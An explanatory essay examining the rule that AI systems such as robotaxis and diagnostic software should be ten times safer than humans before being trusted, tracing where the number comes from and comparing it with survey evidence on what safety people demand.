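# The ten-times-safer-than-a-human rule for trusting AI, and why it is hard to justify

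## The rule and the terms needed to test it

The ten-times-safer rule is a rule of thumb for deciding when to trust an AI system with a safety-critical task, meaning one in which mistakes injure or kill people. Under the rule, the system must first do the task about ten times more safely than a person would. People state the rule most explicitly about driving. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argued on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), that automated vehicles in large-scale use should be at least ten times safer than human drivers. *Safety First, Always*, a 2026 proposal from Families for Safe Streets, an organization of people who lost relatives or suffered serious injuries in traffic, makes the same number a condition for full commercial deployment. The same test could apply outside driving, such as when a hospital considers software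 that reads scans.

The rule combines three claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject others. The first is that someone can measure how many times safer the system is than a human. The second is that the right threshold is ten, rather than two or a hundred. The third is that a system that meets the threshold deserves trust, so people are right to ride in it or rely on its advice. Someone may believe that a robotaxi company has counted its crashes honestly and still think a factor of two is enough. A doctor may accept that a diagnostic program makes a tenth as many errors as her colleagues and still not know whether its answer is right for a particular patient.

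### From percentages to multiples

The ten in the rule is a safety ratio, which is the human rate of harm divided by the AI system's rate, for the same kind of harm and the same exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity that a rate covers, such as miles driven or cases read. A ratio of 1 means the system and the person are equally safe, and a ratio below 1 means the system is more dangerous.

Suppose radiologists read 10,000 chest scans and miss 40 tumours, while a program reads the same scans and misses 4. The safety ratio for missed tumours is 40 divided by 4, which is 10, so the program passes. But if the radiologists also raised false alarms about 300 healthy patients and the program about 600, the ratio for false alarms is 300 divided by 600, which is 0.5. Both ratios are correct, so "ten times safer" means little until someone names the harm. Both also depend on a reference standard,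 which is the answer that counts as correct (here, perhaps the result of a later biopsy).

Companies mostly publish percentages, so the safety ratio usually has to be calculated from them. If a system causes a fraction *p* less harm than people do, it still causes 1 − *p* of the harm they would, so its safety ratio is 1 / (1 − *p*).

| Reduction in harm | Harm left, for every 100 injuries under human control | Safety ratio |
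|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 75% | 25 | 4 |
| 82% | 18 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

As the percentage reduction in injuries grows, the ratio rises slowly at first and then steeply, so at high percentages it is very sensitive to small changes. Going from no reduction to 50% prevents half of all injuries but raises the ratio only from 1 to 2. An improvement from 95% to 99% prevents four more injuries in every hundred and raises the ratio from 20 to 100. The percentage is therefore the better guide to how many people a system spares from injury, while the ratio describes how rare the remaining failures are.

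Through June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, or a safety ratio of 5.6. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 94.82%, a ratio of 19.3, which Waymo's post of 24 September 2026 rounds to 95%, or "20x fewer". The same cars over the same miles were therefore more than ten times safer than the benchmark for serious crashes, but less than ten times safer for injury-causing crashes overall.

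Waymo's releases show how sensitive the multiple is to small changes in the percentage. An earlier release put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 92%, a ratio of 12.5. The June 2026 update put it at 94%, or 16.7, and by September it was 95%, or 20. A three-point rise in the percentage had increased the multiple by 60%. The multiple also depends on a small number of crashes. Waymo's latest figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. One more would lower the ratio to 14.5, and one fewer would raise it to 29.

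Mixing ratios with percentage reductions causes confusion. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* reports Koopman's call for cars "10 times safer" than the average human shortly before it describes a forecast with cars that are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer. Only the 90 percent car meets Koopman's standard, since 10 percent safer is a ratio of 1.1. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), which reviews the Families for Safe Streets proposal and was written by a contributor to that proposal, argues that at least one company already reaches the tenfold bar, citing Waymo reductions of 94 and 82 percent. But an 82 percent reduction is a ratio of only 5.6, and the proposal asks for a tenfold cut in injuries as well as deaths.

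### Acting alone, under supervision, or as an adviser

Anyone stating a safety ratio also has to say whose performance it measures. A robotaxi with no one at the wheel acts alone, so its crash rate is the rate its passengers and the people around it face. Nearly all the published ratios come from this easy case.

Supervision means that a person watches the system and steps in when needed. Robert (2019), in *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?*, distinguishes the car industry's six levels of automation, 0 to 5, by how much responsibility falls on the human. A level 2 car needs constant supervision. At level 3 the driver can relax more but must still intervene when needed. A level 4 car has no driver and works only within an operating domain, the places and conditions it is approved for. Robert puts Tesla's Autopilot somewhere between levels 2 and 3, and finds it unclear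 whether its crashes should count as automated-vehicle crashes. Including or excluding them changes the safety ratio between automated and human driving.

A supervised system's crash rate measures the software and its human operator together. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, recount the first recorded pedestrian death involving a car with an automated driving system, in 2018. The car detected the pedestrian less than six seconds before the crash, failed to predict her path and did not slow down. Its design relied on the operator to take over, but the operator was looking at her phone. A ratio for the software alone would have left out the operator's failure.

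The remaining arrangement is decision support, where the AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. In the invented scan-reader example, the ratio of 10 describes the program reading alone, but patients get the radiologist's decision. If she dismisses 16 tumours that the program correctly flagged and overlooks the 4 that it missed, 20 patients go home with an undiagnosed tumour, and the ratio falls to 2. The ratio would be different for another radiologist using the same program.

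### Trust and calibrated trust

The rule is about when to trust a machine, so testing it requires a definition of trust. The standard treatment, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as a person's attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust differs from reliance, which is what the person then does, and from trustworthiness, which is the machine's actual capability. The three do not always match. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

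Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, describe distrustful drivers who make the same mistake as the mill operators by keeping control of the car when the automation could drive more safely.

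Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* links over-reliance to automation bias, in which people defer to a system's output even when they have evidence against it. Making people trust a system more will reduce under-reliance but tend to increase over-reliance, so more trust is not an improvement in itself.

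Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability in the case at hand warrants. Matching trust to the case at hand is demanding, and two further properties described by Lee and See explain why. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system about as much as an excellent one. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose that all 4 of the scan reader's misses were tumours behind the heart. A radiologist whose trust has high specificity would check that region herself and rely on the program everywhere else. She could not learn where the misses occurred from the overall ratio of 10, because it is an average over 10,000 scans.

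Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust in a machine, which are performance, process and purpose. Performance is the machine's record. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether people are using it for that. The tenfold rule relies on performance alone, which is attractive because outsiders can count crashes but cannot easily inspect a neural network. However, according to the research Lee and See review, trust with a single basis can be volatile.

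### The competing standards

Among the several alternatives to the tenfold rule, the main one is parity, which engineers call positive risk balance. It requires an automated system to cause no more harm overall than the human activity it replaces, which means a ratio of 1 or better. The idea became widely known through a German government ethics commission. According to iMOVE's summary, the commission concluded in 2017 that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers (a "positive balance of risk").

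The same car's ratio changes with the human benchmark in that comparison, and writers choose different benchmarks. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) examines an industry white paper that calls for fewer crashes than the average human driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle as the benchmark. It also lists the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must do at least as well overall as the one before it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a comparison that includes only unimpaired drivers.

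A second kind of standard compares the system with a competent human operator instead of the statistical average. UN News (2026) reports that new UN regulations require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Regulators can apply this standard to a particular situation, for example by asking whether a competent driver would have braked, without waiting for a crash rate.

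Other standards set an absolute limit on harm, without comparing the AI to a human. *Risk Management Core* (2023) gives a limit on deaths per year as one possible standard, alongside the positive balance of risk. *Positive Trust Balance* raises a stricter one, a goal of zero losses in which the car is at fault.

These standards can also be combined. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay written after the blog post, Koopman keeps positive risk balance as one of several constraints and argues that no single number can represent them all. He imagines an America in which every car drives itself and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, a safety ratio of 4, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. The public would probably object just as strongly if the ratio were 10 and the victims were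 4,000 schoolchildren.

The tenfold rule, like parity, is a relative standard, so it depends on how well people drive. If human drivers halved their crash rate next year, every robotaxi's ratio would halve too, with no change in the robotaxis. Waymo's figures for two cities show how this differs from an absolute limit. In San Francisco its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 6.71. In Phoenix the figures were 0.56 and 1.95. The ratio is therefore 10 in San Francisco and 3.5 in Phoenix. A tenfold rule would pass San Francisco and fail Phoenix, while a regulator with an absolute limit would rank Phoenix first because Waymo's crash rate was slightly lower there. The ranking by ratio has some merit, because San Francisco's streets may be harder to drive and the ratio accounts for that.

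Another weakness of relative standards, which Thieme and colleagues raise, is that an autonomous system may have fewer everyday accidents than a human-operated one but a greater potential for catastrophe. Thousands of cars that run the same software can share a fault or be compromised by the same hacker, and a ratio of average accident rates will not reflect that risk until a catastrophe occurs.

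## Where the number ten comes from

Someone setting a safety threshold can calculate it, for instance from the risks people already accept, or pick a round number. Engineers and psychologists tried to calculate one decades before robotaxis carried passengers. One of the best-known attempts, by the American engineer Chauncey Starr in 1969, produced a factor of about a thousand.

### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

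Starr wanted criteria that a government could use to decide how much risk a large technology may impose on the public. He looked for them in behaviour, reasoning that if people keep doing something that kills a known number of them each year, they must think the benefit is worth it. Researchers call this approach revealed preferences. As Otway and Cohen (1975) describe in *Revealed Preferences*, Starr estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit of several activities and plotted one against the other. He drew one curve through the activities people choose and another through those they have little choice about. The voluntary curve lay about three orders of magnitude higher, so he inferred that the public will accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from what it chooses as from what others impose on it.

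Starr, for example, turned such a finding into a standard when he examined electricity. He counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station, assumed that society had struck an acceptable balance at that level, and used it as the test for nuclear plants.

Starr's finding that people accept about a thousand times less risk when they have no say does not justify requiring a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver. Using it that way treats ordinary driving as a voluntary risk, because the driver chooses to drive and controls the car. It treats driverless cars as an involuntary risk, because a robotaxi passenger gives up control and a pedestrian never agreed to share the street with software. But Starr put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, along with commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. By his classification, a person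 who swaps an ordinary car for a driverless one moves from one involuntary risk to another.

The evidence for the factor itself is also weak. Those four items made up the entire involuntary curve. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the graph was arbitrary, and without them only three points remain. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same data by computer, voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth power. Those curves cross, so the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is not constant. If it is 1,000 at some level of benefit, it falls to about 54 when the benefit doubles and to about 10 when the benefit triples.

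That ten is an artifact of the curve fit. Otway and Cohen warn that with so few points, moving just one can change the curve drastically, and a different valuation method can easily move a point. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but they show that another reasonable method gives about $100. They call any numerical relationship between the two kinds of risk speculative.

Revealed preferences have a deeper problem that more data would not fix. Accident records give the actual risk, but people act on the risk they perceive. A motorist who did not know how dangerous cars were did not accept that danger in any useful sense. People's choices also depend on things other than risk. Starr had taken the growth of car travel as a sign that people found its falling risk acceptable, but Otway and Cohen point out that while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, real disposable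 income grew about fourfold, so many people may have just become able to afford a car. Starr attached caveats to his results, but later writers often cited the numbers without them.

### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, about 30 activities and technologies. For each one, the participants estimated the existing risk and the benefit, and said how much risk they would accept.

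Starr's method treats existing risks as acceptable because society has settled on them. The participants disagreed, generally considering current risks too high. Their estimates of existing risk had little systematic relation to their estimates of benefit. A relation appeared only in the levels of risk they said would be acceptable, which were higher for more beneficial activities.

Fischhoff's team also studied nine characteristics of each risk and reduced them to two dimensions, which helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Almost 40 years later, other researchers repeated the study with a diverse group of US residents. The ranking of risks had barely changed, and the two dimensions were dread and uncertainty. Dread had more influence than in the original study, and it more strongly reflected whether a risk was voluntary and whether people could control it.

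Surveys have their own weaknesses. Seventy-six members of one civic group do not represent a country. People can also demand more safety on a questionnaire without giving anything up, whereas in life the safer product may cost more or arrive years later. Still, the survey evidence supports part of Starr's idea, which is that people tolerate less risk when they dread it and cannot control it. That is a reason to expect people to want some safety margin for driverless cars, but it doesn't show how large the margin should be. Researchers have asked about the size directly in later surveys.

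### Tesla's forecast

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was using the number ten by September 2014. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Tesla's fully autonomous cars would be "a factor of 10 safer than a person" within six years, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Will Be 10 Times Safer* (2014) and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk*. Neither report gives a reason for the number. Musk was predicting how safe the cars would become, and did not say they should stay off the road until they were that safe.

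He set a lower standard for regulatory approval, without specifying a multiple. Fortune (2015) quotes him as saying that regulators would be comfortable once it was "statistically clear that an autonomous car is safer".

In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, a strategy statement on Tesla's website, Musk (2016) set the company a goal of learning from its whole fleet to develop self-driving that was ten times safer than manual driving. He also applied the number to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which carried the label "beta", a term for unfinished software. Musk wrote that the label was there partly to discourage complacency, and that Tesla would remove it once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the US vehicle average.

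This second use comes closest to a tenfold rule, but it applied only to a label, because Tesla was already selling Autopilot. Musk argued that delaying Autopilot over bad press or legal liability would be "morally reprehensible", because drivers who used it correctly were already significantly safer than people driving by themselves. In effect, he required only a safety ratio above 1 for release.

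Musk gave no reason for ten in either place. He did give a basis for another multiple in the same document, crediting a five- to tenfold improvement in car production to a physics analysis from first principles. On safety, he cited a national average of one death per 89 million miles and noted that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. Over twice that distance, human drivers would average two deaths and a system ten times safer would average 0.2, so even a record of no deaths could not have shown that Autopilot was ten times safer.

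Tesla makes a more modest claim to regulators. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for approval of its supervised self-driving system, the company claims "equivalent or superior" safety.

### Ten as common knowledge

Other people turned the number into a requirement. In the CleanTechnica article *Robotaxis*, Maarten Vinkhuyzen starts from the common saying that Tesla's software needs to be ten times better or safer than a human driver. He does not trace the saying to anyone, and he would himself accept software that was two or three times better.

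He comes close to deriving the number. He attributes about 90% of crashes to drunkenness, texting, dozing off, reckless speeding and similar behaviour, none of which would occur with a machine driving. Removing those crashes would leave about 10% of the total, a safety ratio of about 10.

Vinkhuyzen gives no source for the 90%, and the arithmetic works only if the machine adds no mistakes of its own. Suppose it avoids 90 of every 100 human crashes but causes 5 that a human would have avoided. Then there are 15 crashes, and the ratio drops from 10 to 6.7. Vinkhuyzen worries about these new crashes and expects the public to reject driverless cars even at a ratio of 10, because most of the remaining deaths would come from errors no human would make. His 90% is also an estimate of what a good machine could achieve, which doesn't show what the public should demand without a further argument.

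### Mobileye's factor of a thousand

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued for a target 100 times stricter than Musk's. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and consider it "reasonable to assume" that society will want machines to reduce this to one per billion because, they argue, people are unlikely to tolerate road deaths caused by machines. In a footnote, they say that air-bag fatality rates and aviation standards inspired the estimate, and that the probability of a wing spontaneously detaching from an aircraft in mid-air is one in a billion.

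This is more of a justification than Musk offered, but it is a loose analogy. Losing a wing is one of many ways for an aircraft to crash, whereas the driving figure covers fatal accidents of every kind. The human rate is also rough. At the average speed of 30 miles per hour that Mobileye's researchers assume, the one death per 89 million miles that Musk quoted works out to one per 3 million hours. Against that rate, their target is about 340 times safer than human driving, rather than 1,000.

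The factor of 1,000 also matters to their larger argument. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a car safe by driving enough test miles, and that the industry should adopt their formal model of safe driving. They calculate that showing a car is 1,000 times safer than a human driver would take about 30 billion miles, and that testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. By the same arithmetic, showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes at least 30 million miles, and showing that it is ten times safer takes at least 300 million. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The required mileage looks out of reach mainly because they chose 1,000, though their objection about software changes would still hold with a smaller factor.

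### The Gain and Guard Rule

The clearest current version of the tenfold rule is the Gain and Guard Rule, which Families for Safe Streets proposed in June 2026 in *Safety First, Always*. It applies to full-scale commercial deployment, so supervised pilots could begin at lower multiples. The rule has two parts:

- **Gain.** The company must demonstrate at least a tenfold reduction in the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes, compared with human driving. The figure is an average over all the operating domains for which the system has authorization, and domains with more driving count for more.
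- **Guard.** The system must not increase any of those rates in any single authorized domain.

An invented example with two domains illustrates why the rule needs both parts.

| Operating domain | Miles driven | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Injury crashes by the system | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 100 million | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Heavy rain | 1 million | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
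| Both | 101 million | 204 | 16 | 12.8 |

The system passes Gain on injury crashes, with a ratio of 12.8, but fails Guard because it is more dangerous than human drivers in heavy rain. If Gain were the only test, the company could offset its record in the rain with easy miles in sunshine. To pass Guard as well, it would have to improve the system or stop driving in heavy rain.

The result depends on how the regulator defines a domain. If all weather counted as one domain, the table would have a single row and the system would pass. If the regulator divided the city into hundreds of domains by street type, hour and weather, some domains would have so few miles that one unlucky crash could make the whole system fail.

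Changing Lanes supports the rule but identifies this as its main weakness. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million vehicle-miles, so in a small domain nobody could tell a dangerous system from an unlucky one by counting deaths, and the problem gets worse as the cars get safer. The review suggests judging single domains by more common events, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations. It also recommends that states agree in advance on a shared list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each.

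Even within a single domain, an average can hide harm to some groups of people. A car might be safe overall on every kind of street and still be worse at detecting people in wheelchairs. According to Changing Lanes, the framework therefore requires cars to detect pedestrians equally well across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices to be certified.

### The reasons for choosing ten

Marco Conner, the organization's policy counsel, gives its reasons in a Streetsblog USA op-ed, *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. He first argues that being as safe as human drivers isn't enough. Drivers on American roads killed more than 40,000 people in 2023, and Conner thinks using them as the standard is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt.

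The seat-belt argument is a good reason to want a ratio above 1, but not to choose 10 over 3 or 30. If every car were driverless, a ratio of 3 would cut annual deaths from 40,000 to about 13,300, a ratio of 10 to 4,000, and a ratio of 30 to about 1,300.

Conner also says that early evidence suggests ten is achievable, citing Waymo's claims to be roughly eight to 12 times safer than human drivers. Changing Lanes defends the number similarly, arguing that regulators have found the right bar if some systems clear it and others cannot. However, a bar chosen this way depends on how safe the industry's systems already are. If the best company were only three times safer than human drivers, the same reasoning would lead to a bar of about three. Knowing what is feasible keeps regulators from demanding the impossible, but it does not establish how much danger the public should have to accept.

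The comparison with aviation suggests a much larger number. Conner writes that commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving, measured in deaths per passenger-mile. He calls ten a floor and wants it to rise toward 100 in the long term, to bring cars closer to airliners. The gap between flying and driving varies with the period and the measure. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, put it at 70 for people travelling the same route between 1982 and 1986. Mobileye's researchers also drew on aviation and arrived at a target of 1,000. Since the same comparison accompanies a floor of 10, a goal of 100 and a target of 1,000, it cannot be what determines any of them.

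Aviation supports the rest of the framework better than it supports the number ten. Conner says flying became safe because regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers, engineers build in backup systems, and independent investigators use each crash to improve the whole industry. These methods find and remove faults, and they don't depend on comparing aircraft with cars. *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026), the Families for Safe Streets press release for the 75-page framework, also emphasizes the rest of the framework. It advertises "a specific threshold, evidence" and a way to enforce the rule, but neither the press release nor the op-ed contains a calculation that leads to ten.

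Some of the number's current supporters did not reach it independently. The press release lists both Phil Koopman and Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, as contributors to the framework. Three years earlier, Koopman had called for a factor of at least ten on the separate ground that uncertainty about a new system calls for a margin.

### Ten outside driving

None of these statements about vehicles derives the number ten, so they would not justify a hospital's use of it. Amy Cohen, the founder and president of Families for Safe Streets, says that medicine and aviation have stronger standards, but she is referring to the standards a technology must meet before release and mentions no multiple.

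Toxicology also has a customary factor of ten, but specifies it more carefully. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* explains that toxicologists often set a reference dose for people by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and dividing it by several factors. Two of these are commonly 10: one allows for differences between animals and humans, and the other for people who are more sensitive than most, such as pregnant women. With these two factors, a harmless daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram in mice becomes 0.5 for humans. Both tens are conventions, but each covers a stated gap in knowledge, so toxicologists can argue about each one separately. The factor for sensitive people is sometimes as low as 1.

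The tenfold rule for AI has no such breakdown. Anyone applying it to a program that reads scans would have to decide what the factor of ten should cover. It might allow for patients unlike those in the test data, errors in the reference standard, or doctors who accept wrong advice. The size of these problems varies between hospitals, and requiring a larger multiple for the program alone may do little about doctors who accept wrong advice.

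## How much safer people say an AI must be

The best-known survey figure for how safe people want driverless cars to be is well below ten. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. They inferred this multiple from answers about how many road deaths people would accept. They never gave respondents a multiple to accept or reject, although writers usually cite the figure as what the public demands.

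### Inferring a multiple from acceptable death rates

Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned each person to consider either ordinary cars or self-driving cars. Everyone read statistics on road deaths and injuries, then rated a series of risks, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

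For each risk, the researchers calculated the share of the group who chose one of the last two answers. They fitted a curve to each group's results, which showed acceptance falling as deaths became more common. From the curve, they could read off the death rate that a given share of the group, such as half, would accept. They then divided the acceptable rate for ordinary cars by the rate for self-driving cars to find how many times safer self-driving cars would have to be.

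Peng Liu said in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that the result came from a single survey and was not conclusive. He and other colleagues later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent report that the average multiple for deaths was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. For injuries the multiples were 2.4 and 4.0, and for crashes that only damaged property they were 3.5 in both countries. The Gain and Guard Rule requires the same tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes, but on average these participants wanted a larger reduction in deaths than in injuries, and less than a tenfold reduction in every category.

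Liu's multiple of four to five is also not a safety ratio, because its baseline is the harm people say they would accept from human drivers. That is much lower than the harm human drivers actually cause, which is the baseline a safety ratio uses.

| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable to half the group, human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
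| Acceptable to half the group, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Acceptable human rate divided by acceptable self-driving rate | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Actual rate divided by acceptable self-driving rate | about 38 | 376 |

The last row shows the safety ratio that would satisfy half of each group if they meant their answers literally. Liu and colleagues call a ratio of four to five the edge of what is "tolerable", and ratios from dozens to hundreds "broadly acceptable". Taken literally, though, the same answers imply that ordinary driving is more than eight times too dangerous for half the participants in South Korea and about 90 times too dangerous for half of those in China, yet people in both countries keep using the roads.

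Four to five is the better estimate if people understate the risk they would tolerate by the same factor for both kinds of car. That is plausible, since both groups answered the same questions, but we can't confirm it from the survey. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that many people struggle to interpret very small numbers. Someone who has no sense of the difference between one death in 100,000 and one in a million may still answer differently for each, and the multiple depends on those answers.

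In a separate, more direct test of the result, Liu's team asked 120 young South Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver, and compared their answers with those of students who had imagined a taxi driver of average safety. On a ten-point scale, the two groups found the risk almost equally acceptable (4.61 for the self-driving taxi and 4.62 for the human driver). Willingness to ride was 5.58 for the self-driving taxi and 6.04 for the human driver, a difference that could be due to chance. When the self-driving taxi was only as safe as the human driver, willingness to ride in it was 4.64. Making the taxi five times as safe therefore seems to close most of the gap, but the team tested nothing between one and five, so a factor of two or three might have worked as well.

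The participants still feared the safer taxi more than the human driver. But lower trust, rather than fear, explained why people found the risk of an equally safe self-driving car less acceptable. Participants may not have fully believed the safety level in the description. If so, they want a higher multiple partly because they doubt the claim, and stronger evidence could lower the multiple.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

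Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested two explanations for why people ask for so much safety. One is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average at many tasks, including driving. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person.

Their first study used a nationally representative American sample, with 1,745 people in the analysis. Half said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. They answered on a slider from 0%, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100%, meaning none. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. Everyone also estimated what percentage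 of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove the way they did. The median answer was 66%, which amounts to claiming to be 2.9 times safer than average.

Such beliefs change how people interpret a published safety ratio. Suppose a driver believes she has half as many crashes as the average driver, which gives her a safety ratio of 2. To estimate how much safer a car would make her, she divides its ratio by her own. A car twice as safe as average gives 2 / 2 = 1, or no gain. A car that only matches the average gives 0.5, so she thinks it would double her risk. A car ten times safer than average seems to her five times safer than her own driving. By the same arithmetic, the median respondent in Shariff's study would need a ratio of 2.9 to break even and almost 9 to cut his risk to a third.

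Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, concludes that "safer than a human driver" may not be a good enough benchmark for widespread acceptance, because most drivers consider themselves better than average. A driver who believes she is already at least as safe as the car is reasoning correctly when she concludes that it would not make her safer. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* makes this point with a car that has nine accidents for every ten that average drivers have, in which a driver who is much better than average would be less safe.

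More people can truthfully make this claim than it might seem. If nine out of ten drivers have one crash each over some period and the tenth has 11, the average is two crashes, so nine of the ten are twice as safe as average. Dangerous drivers can raise the average in the same way on real roads, so a high self-rating on Shariff's first scale is not always a mistake.

The second study removed this problem by using percentiles, since only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median respondent, out of 896, still rated themselves safer than 76% of American drivers, so the group as a whole must have been overestimating its safety.

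It is less clear that these inflated self-ratings cause the high demands. In the first study, people who rated themselves above a given safety level (50%, 75% or 90%) had about a quarter of the odds of accepting a self-driving car at that level as people who rated themselves below it. The link was weaker on the percentile scale, where they had a little over half the odds. A correlation like this could also arise if some people tend to drag every slider to the right.

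Shariff and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,925 people and told half of them about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one example. This lowered people's ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for a human driver, but had no detectable effect on the standard they set for a self-driving car.

That result makes algorithm aversion seem the more persistent cause. In the same experiment, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. A few people were more lenient toward the self-driving car. In the second study, 19 respondents would have ridden in one that ranked among the very worst drivers, while only one would have ridden with a human who drove that badly.

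A third possible cause is betrayal aversion, which means reacting especially badly to harm from something meant to protect you. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which people awarded larger damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If people react the same way to cars, companies that advertise safety may raise the standard by which people judge their crashes.

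### What doctors and the public want from medical AI

Patients want a medical program to do better than the professional. The better-than-average effect cannot explain this, because most patients have no diagnostic skill of their own to overrate. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed questionnaires in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three tasks and how well people perform them: deciding which patients with chest pain need referral, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. Respondents gave the maximum number of cases that an AI system should be allowed to miss or to refer needlessly.

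Physicians and members of the public gave the minimum they would accept on two measures. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the percentage of people without it whom the test correctly clears. In the chest pain example, a nurse had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 34%. Physicians wanted the AI system to reach 95% sensitivity, the public wanted 100%, and both groups wanted 50% specificity.

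| Chest pain triage | Nurse | Limit set by physicians | Limit set by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, per 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred needlessly, per 100 patients who need no referral | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Safety ratio for missed emergencies | 1 | 3.2 | no finite ratio |
| Safety ratio for needless referrals | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A tenfold rule would allow the AI system 1.6 missed emergencies and 6.6 needless referrals. For missed emergencies, that is stricter than the physicians' limit but looser than the public's, which cannot be expressed as a multiple. For needless referrals, it is far stricter than respondents asked for. They wanted the system to do better than the nurse on both measures, but they cared much more about missed emergencies, and a single multiple cannot represent that preference.

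Rasmus Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that a program could avoid missing any emergencies by declaring everyone sick. The news release attributes the difference between the groups to how they weigh a missed case against unnecessary tests. Interviews in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* suggest something similar. Physicians, unlike patients, mainly judged AI by measures such as error rates, and they worried about false positives.

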